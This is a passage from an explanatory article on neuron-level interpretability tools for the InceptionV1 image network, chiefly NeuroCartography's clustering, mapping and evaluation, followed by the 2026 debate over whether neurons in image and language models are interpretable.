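Neither plan seems to have led to a published result. *Interactive Scalable Discovery of Concepts, Evolutions, and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, Park's 2022 summary of her planned dissertation, presents Bluff as a way to find malfunctioning parts of a network but mentions no user study of it and no neuron editing. Park groups Bluff with SkeletonVis, a 2021 tool from the same lab that shows how attacks manipulate the body joints that models use to recognize human actions. She also writes that her research contributed to GARD,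 a programme on deception of AI systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which helped fund Bluff.

*DetectorDetective* (Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, 2022), another follow-up from Chau's group without Hohman, examines a network that locates objects as well as naming them. It shows an ordinary picture and its PGD-attacked version side by side at each stage of the network. In one example, the network correctly finds a kite in the original but detects several objects in the empty sky of the attacked version. Like the Bluff paper, it relies on example scenarios and reports no user study.

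Das and colleagues last updated Bluff's code in May 2023. Its instructions cover how to make attacked pictures and compute the scores, so other researchers could rerun the weak-versus-strong comparison with matched pictures. Their suggested citation mistakenly gives Bluff's title with CNN Explainer's list of authors. Hohman is on both lists, but anyone who copies the citation will leave out Firstman and Emily Rogers and name Wang as first author.

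## How NeuroCartography groups and maps neurons

Summit and Bluff show neurons one at a time, but a network often has several neurons that detect the same thing. In InceptionV1's layer mixed4c, for example, neurons 460 and 483 both respond to dog faces. Someone who inspected only the first might think the network relied on it to recognize dogs, when the second could perhaps serve just as well. Researchers had already pointed out groups of similar neurons in InceptionV1 but had picked the examples by hand. Park and colleagues built NeuroCartography to find the groups automatically.

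NeuroCartography clusters neurons in the same layer that detect the same concept, such as the faces of different dog breeds. It also places neurons from every layer on a map, where neurons for related concepts, such as dog faces and dog tails, should be close together.

### Finding neurons that detect the same thing

NeuroCartography groups neurons roughly at first and then refines the groups. This avoids comparing every pair of neurons, which would be slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

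For the rough grouping, it finds the 200 images, out of ImageNet's 1.2 million, that activate each neuron most strongly. Two neurons are similar if they share many of these images. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared images divided by the number of different images in the two sets combined:

$$s=\frac{|X_i\cap X_j|}{|X_i\cup X_j|}$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the two neurons' top images. If the neurons share 36 images, they have 200 + 200 − 36 = 364 different images between them, and their similarity is 36/364, or about 0.1.

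Min-hashing estimates the Jaccard similarity of two neurons' image sets without comparing the sets directly. Suppose all 1.2 million images are shuffled, and the first to appear from each neuron's 200 is recorded. The two neurons have the same first image only if the first image from their combined set belongs to both, and the probability of that equals their Jaccard similarity.

NeuroCartography repeats the shuffle many times and divides the answers into $b$ bands of $r$ answers each. Two neurons match if they agree on all $r$ answers in at least one band. This is locality-sensitive hashing, and it is fast because the program can sort neurons into buckets by their answers and never has to go through all the pairs. The probability of a match is

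$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

since $s^r$ is the chance of agreeing on a whole band and $(1-s^r)^b$ is the chance of failing in every band. A larger $r$ makes matching harder and a larger $b$ makes it easier.

In the first stage, $r$ is 3 and $b$ is 2,000. Two neurons with a similarity of only 0.1 agree on a given band one time in a thousand, but they agree on at least one of the 2,000 bands about 86% of the time. Such a lenient test can group car neurons with road neurons because cars and roads appear in the same photographs.

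The second stage separates them by where in the image each neuron is active. NeuroCartography samples up to 100 of a group's top images and marks every cell with a value above zero in each neuron's activation map. It then applies the same hashing to the marked cells. A car neuron is active over the car and a road neuron mostly below it, so they share few marked cells.

Here $r$ is 15 and $b$ is 20, which makes matching much stricter. Two neurons with an overlap of 0.8 on an image match about 51% of the time, and two with an overlap of 0.6 match only about 1% of the time. But a match on any one sampled image is enough to group them. If two neurons overlapped by 0.6 on all 100 images, and matches were independent across images, they would match at least once about 60% of the time.

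Park and colleagues call the marked cells "highly activated", but any cell with a positive value is marked. That could be a problem for neurons that are weakly active almost everywhere. Two unrelated neurons, each active in a random 90% of cells, would overlap by about 0.82 by chance.

Park and colleagues chose $r$ by trying a range of values and checking whether the image patches in the resulting clusters looked coherent. As with Summit, processing all 1,000 classes took less than a day. Running the images through InceptionV1 twice took most of that time, at about five hours per run.

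### Mapping related concepts

To map neurons, NeuroCartography gives each one a vector, or list of numbers, and adjusts the vectors until neurons that often respond to the same images have similar ones. It learns from pairs of neurons, which it forms by taking each image, listing the neurons that have it among their top 200 images, shuffling the list and pairing each neuron with the next. If the shuffled list is "dog face, furry body, dog tail", "furry body" is paired with each of the other two, but they are not paired with each other. Their vectors still end up close together because both are pulled towards the vector for "furry body".

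For each pair of neurons $i$ and $j$, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$-\log\sigma(V_i\cdot V_j)-\sum_{m=1}^{10}\Big[\log\big(1-\sigma(V_i\cdot V_m)\big)+\log\big(1-\sigma(V_j\cdot V_m)\big)\Big]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the vectors $V_i$ and $V_j$ point the same way. The sum implements negative sampling, in which the program picks ten neurons at random from the same layer and pushes their vectors away from the pair. Without the sum, giving every neuron the same long vector would be a perfect solution. Some of the random neurons will be related to the pair, but most won't be.

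An algorithm called UMAP then reduces the vectors to two dimensions, keeping neighbours together where possible. The user sees the map beside a graph of the clusters that matter for a chosen class. NeuroCartography draws this graph by averaging Summit-style importance and influence scores over each cluster. In one of the paper's examples, an imagined user called Sarah studies the Maltese dog class and notices that one neuron in a dog-face cluster is far from the others on the map. She clicks on it and finds that its neighbours detect furry bodies and furry heads.

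On the map, Park and colleagues also noticed a few neurons far from all the rest, and the patches showed that they responded to watermarks. A watermark can appear on a picture of a car, a dog or a pineapple, so these neurons often respond to the same images as each other but not regularly to the same images as any particular object neurons. Distances on a two-dimensional map can be misleading, but the clustering also grouped together four of the watermark neurons in mixed5b. This evidence is partly independent of the map, because the clustering uses the same top images but also checks where in them the neurons are active.

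The map can't show whether the watermark neurons affect the labels InceptionV1 assigns. If most photographs of some product carried a seller's watermark, a network could learn to recognize the watermark and rely less on the product itself.

### Activating a concept by hand

Summit and Bluff record what happens when a network processes pictures. NeuroCartography also lets the user activate a cluster of neurons directly, through a feature called the concept cascade. When the user clicks on a cluster, the program sets every cell in its neurons' activation maps to 1, without any input image. It then passes these values forward through the network's connections to find which later clusters respond.

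Park and colleagues started from a dog-face cluster in mixed4c and followed the cascade to more specific concepts in later layers, such as furry dog faces. They found related concepts for beagles and Appenzellers as well as Maltese dogs. The cascade also reached a "bear face" cluster, which matters little for recognizing a Maltese.

The cascade is better evidence of a connection between two clusters than seeing both respond to the same photograph, but it is artificial. A real dog face activates only part of a map, and it also activates many other neurons, some of which may suppress the later clusters. A value of 1 may also be high for one neuron and low for another. The cascade shows what a cluster can set off by itself, which may differ from what it does when the network processes an image of a dog.

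Park and colleagues also used a cascade to look for curve detectors, which Nick Cammarata and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1. They started the cascade from an early-layer neuron that detects curves of one orientation and found further curve detectors across several layers. The first stage of clustering had grouped these neurons, but the second separated them because each responds only to certain orientations, so they are active along different parts of an outline.

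NeuroCartography in effect treats neurons as detecting the same concept if they are active in the same places. This works for dog faces of different breeds but not for one shape at different angles, even though most people would probably say that all these neurons detect curves.

### Can people see what the clusters have in common?

Park and colleagues tested the clusters on 244 workers in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers made 3,374 judgements. Each task showed image patches for six neurons. Usually five came from one cluster and the sixth was an intruder, chosen at random from the rest of the network. Some of the clusters were NeuroCartography's and others were hand-picked. In 14% of the tasks, all six neurons were chosen at random.

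The workers selected the neurons they thought belonged together, if any, and gave the group a short label. They didn't know how many intruders to expect. In most studies of this kind, people look for the intruder, but having them select the cluster also shows when they leave out a neuron that belongs to it.

| Measure | NeuroCartography's clusters | Hand-picked clusters | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
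| Neuron wrongly included | 11.8% | 6.1% | 30.6% (random sets) |
| AUC for telling members from intruders | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| Similarity of workers' labels | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.301 (labels for different clusters) |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen cluster member was selected by a larger share of workers than a randomly chosen intruder. Park and colleagues calculated it only from workers who thought a set contained a cluster. This probably raises the scores for both kinds of cluster, because it leaves out anyone who saw no pattern. They compared the labels using a language model that converts phrases into vectors, so that "dots" and "round objects" would count as similar.

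The automatic clusters scored slightly worse than the hand-picked ones on every measure but far better than the comparison figures. Most of the automatic clusters probably look coherent to people, but this conclusion calls for some caution because workers also often saw patterns in the random sets, whose neurons were unrelated.

The test may have been a little easy because a cluster's neurons all come from one layer, while the intruder could come from any layer. If five neurons respond to animals and the sixth to a simple texture, a worker can reject the texture without identifying what the animals have in common. The similar labels suggest that workers usually did see something more specific, but intruders from the same layer would have made the test harder. The study also couldn't detect neurons missing from a cluster, so splitting up the curve detectors wouldn't have counted against the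 tool.

The evaluation also did not test what the clusters do in the network, since the workers saw only which images activate the neurons. To test that, researchers would have to disable the neurons, as with Summit's hand detectors and Bluff's red neurons. Park and colleagues suggest that future work remove neurons and track the network's accuracy to see how much the members of a cluster duplicate each other.

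The workers didn't use the map, the graph or the cascade either. Park and colleagues use only example scenarios to illustrate how these features might help an analyst find out why a network makes mistakes.

### One neuron, several concepts

Clustering works best if each neuron detects one concept, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Park and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroCartography can't split such a neuron between clusters.

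Polysemantic neurons could also distort the map. The cat-and-car neuron will form pairs with cat neurons on some images and with car neurons on others. Training then pulls both groups towards it, and so towards each other, even though cats and cars are unrelated. This is a drawback of using indirect links to avoid comparing every pair of neurons.

The usual remedy has been to train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of separate network that Gorton and Lewis used to study attacks, and analyse its features instead of the neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for this approach. Much of his argument concerns InceptionV1.

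Cammarata recalls finding almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer when he first studied it, which he now blames on the architecture. After improving the architecture without changing the size or training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

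If he is right about the V shape, splitting the neuron would be a mistake. Researchers could check by showing the network V shapes in pictures without cats or cars. The example also shows a limit of the Mechanical Turk test, because workers shown patches of cats and cars might well see no connection, even if the neuron responds to a single feature.

His findings don't solve the problem for NeuroCartography, which uses the original InceptionV1. Its late clusters may be much less coherent than its early ones, but Park and colleagues report their results for all layers together, so it's impossible to tell. The watermark neurons do show that parts of mixed5b make sense. Running the tool on Cammarata's improved network would be an interesting comparison.

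The rest of the recent evidence comes from language models, where a neuron is a hidden unit that produces one number for each token (a piece of text) rather than a whole activation map. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7% or so have two related functions. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing.

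In a follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more formally. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is more demanding than asking whether two people would choose similar labels, because a vague or mistaken description would lead to bad predictions. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

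NeuroCartography groups neurons by what activates them, so it would miss connections that only show up in what a neuron contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at both. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist.

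Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still have different functions at different times. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they also found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

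Other researchers are less convinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford described it as little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. But the narrower claim that neurons are a workable unit has support from outside Goodfire and Anthropic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

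Even if most neurons have one clear function, there may be too many to inspect one at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The number rose with model size in every family of standard models. In Gemma 3, it rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

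Both results support the original idea of looking at neurons in groups. Park and colleagues say their techniques can be applied to other kinds of network, but the second clustering stage would need adapting for language models. It could perhaps compare the tokens on which neurons are active instead of the areas of an image.

### Follow-up and criticism

Chau's group later developed ConceptEvo, introduced in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022). ConceptEvo follows how concepts develop while a network trains, whereas NeuroCartography examines a network that has finished training.

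*ConceptExplainer* (2022), a paper from outside the group, presents a tool that uses concepts to explain image classifiers to non-experts. It describes NeuroCartography as potentially useful to experts, such as developers debugging a model, and notes that NeuroCartography's concepts depend on the layer. Dog-face clusters in two consecutive layers are separate, for example, and the user has to work out that they belong together. The map and the cascade both help with this by relating neurons across layers.

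Park and colleagues saw a drawback in their map: it shows all the layers at once, so neurons for simple patterns are mixed with neurons for whole objects. They planned to let users choose which layers to see. They also wanted to label concepts automatically, because they had written every concept name in the paper by hand, including "dog face" and "watermark".
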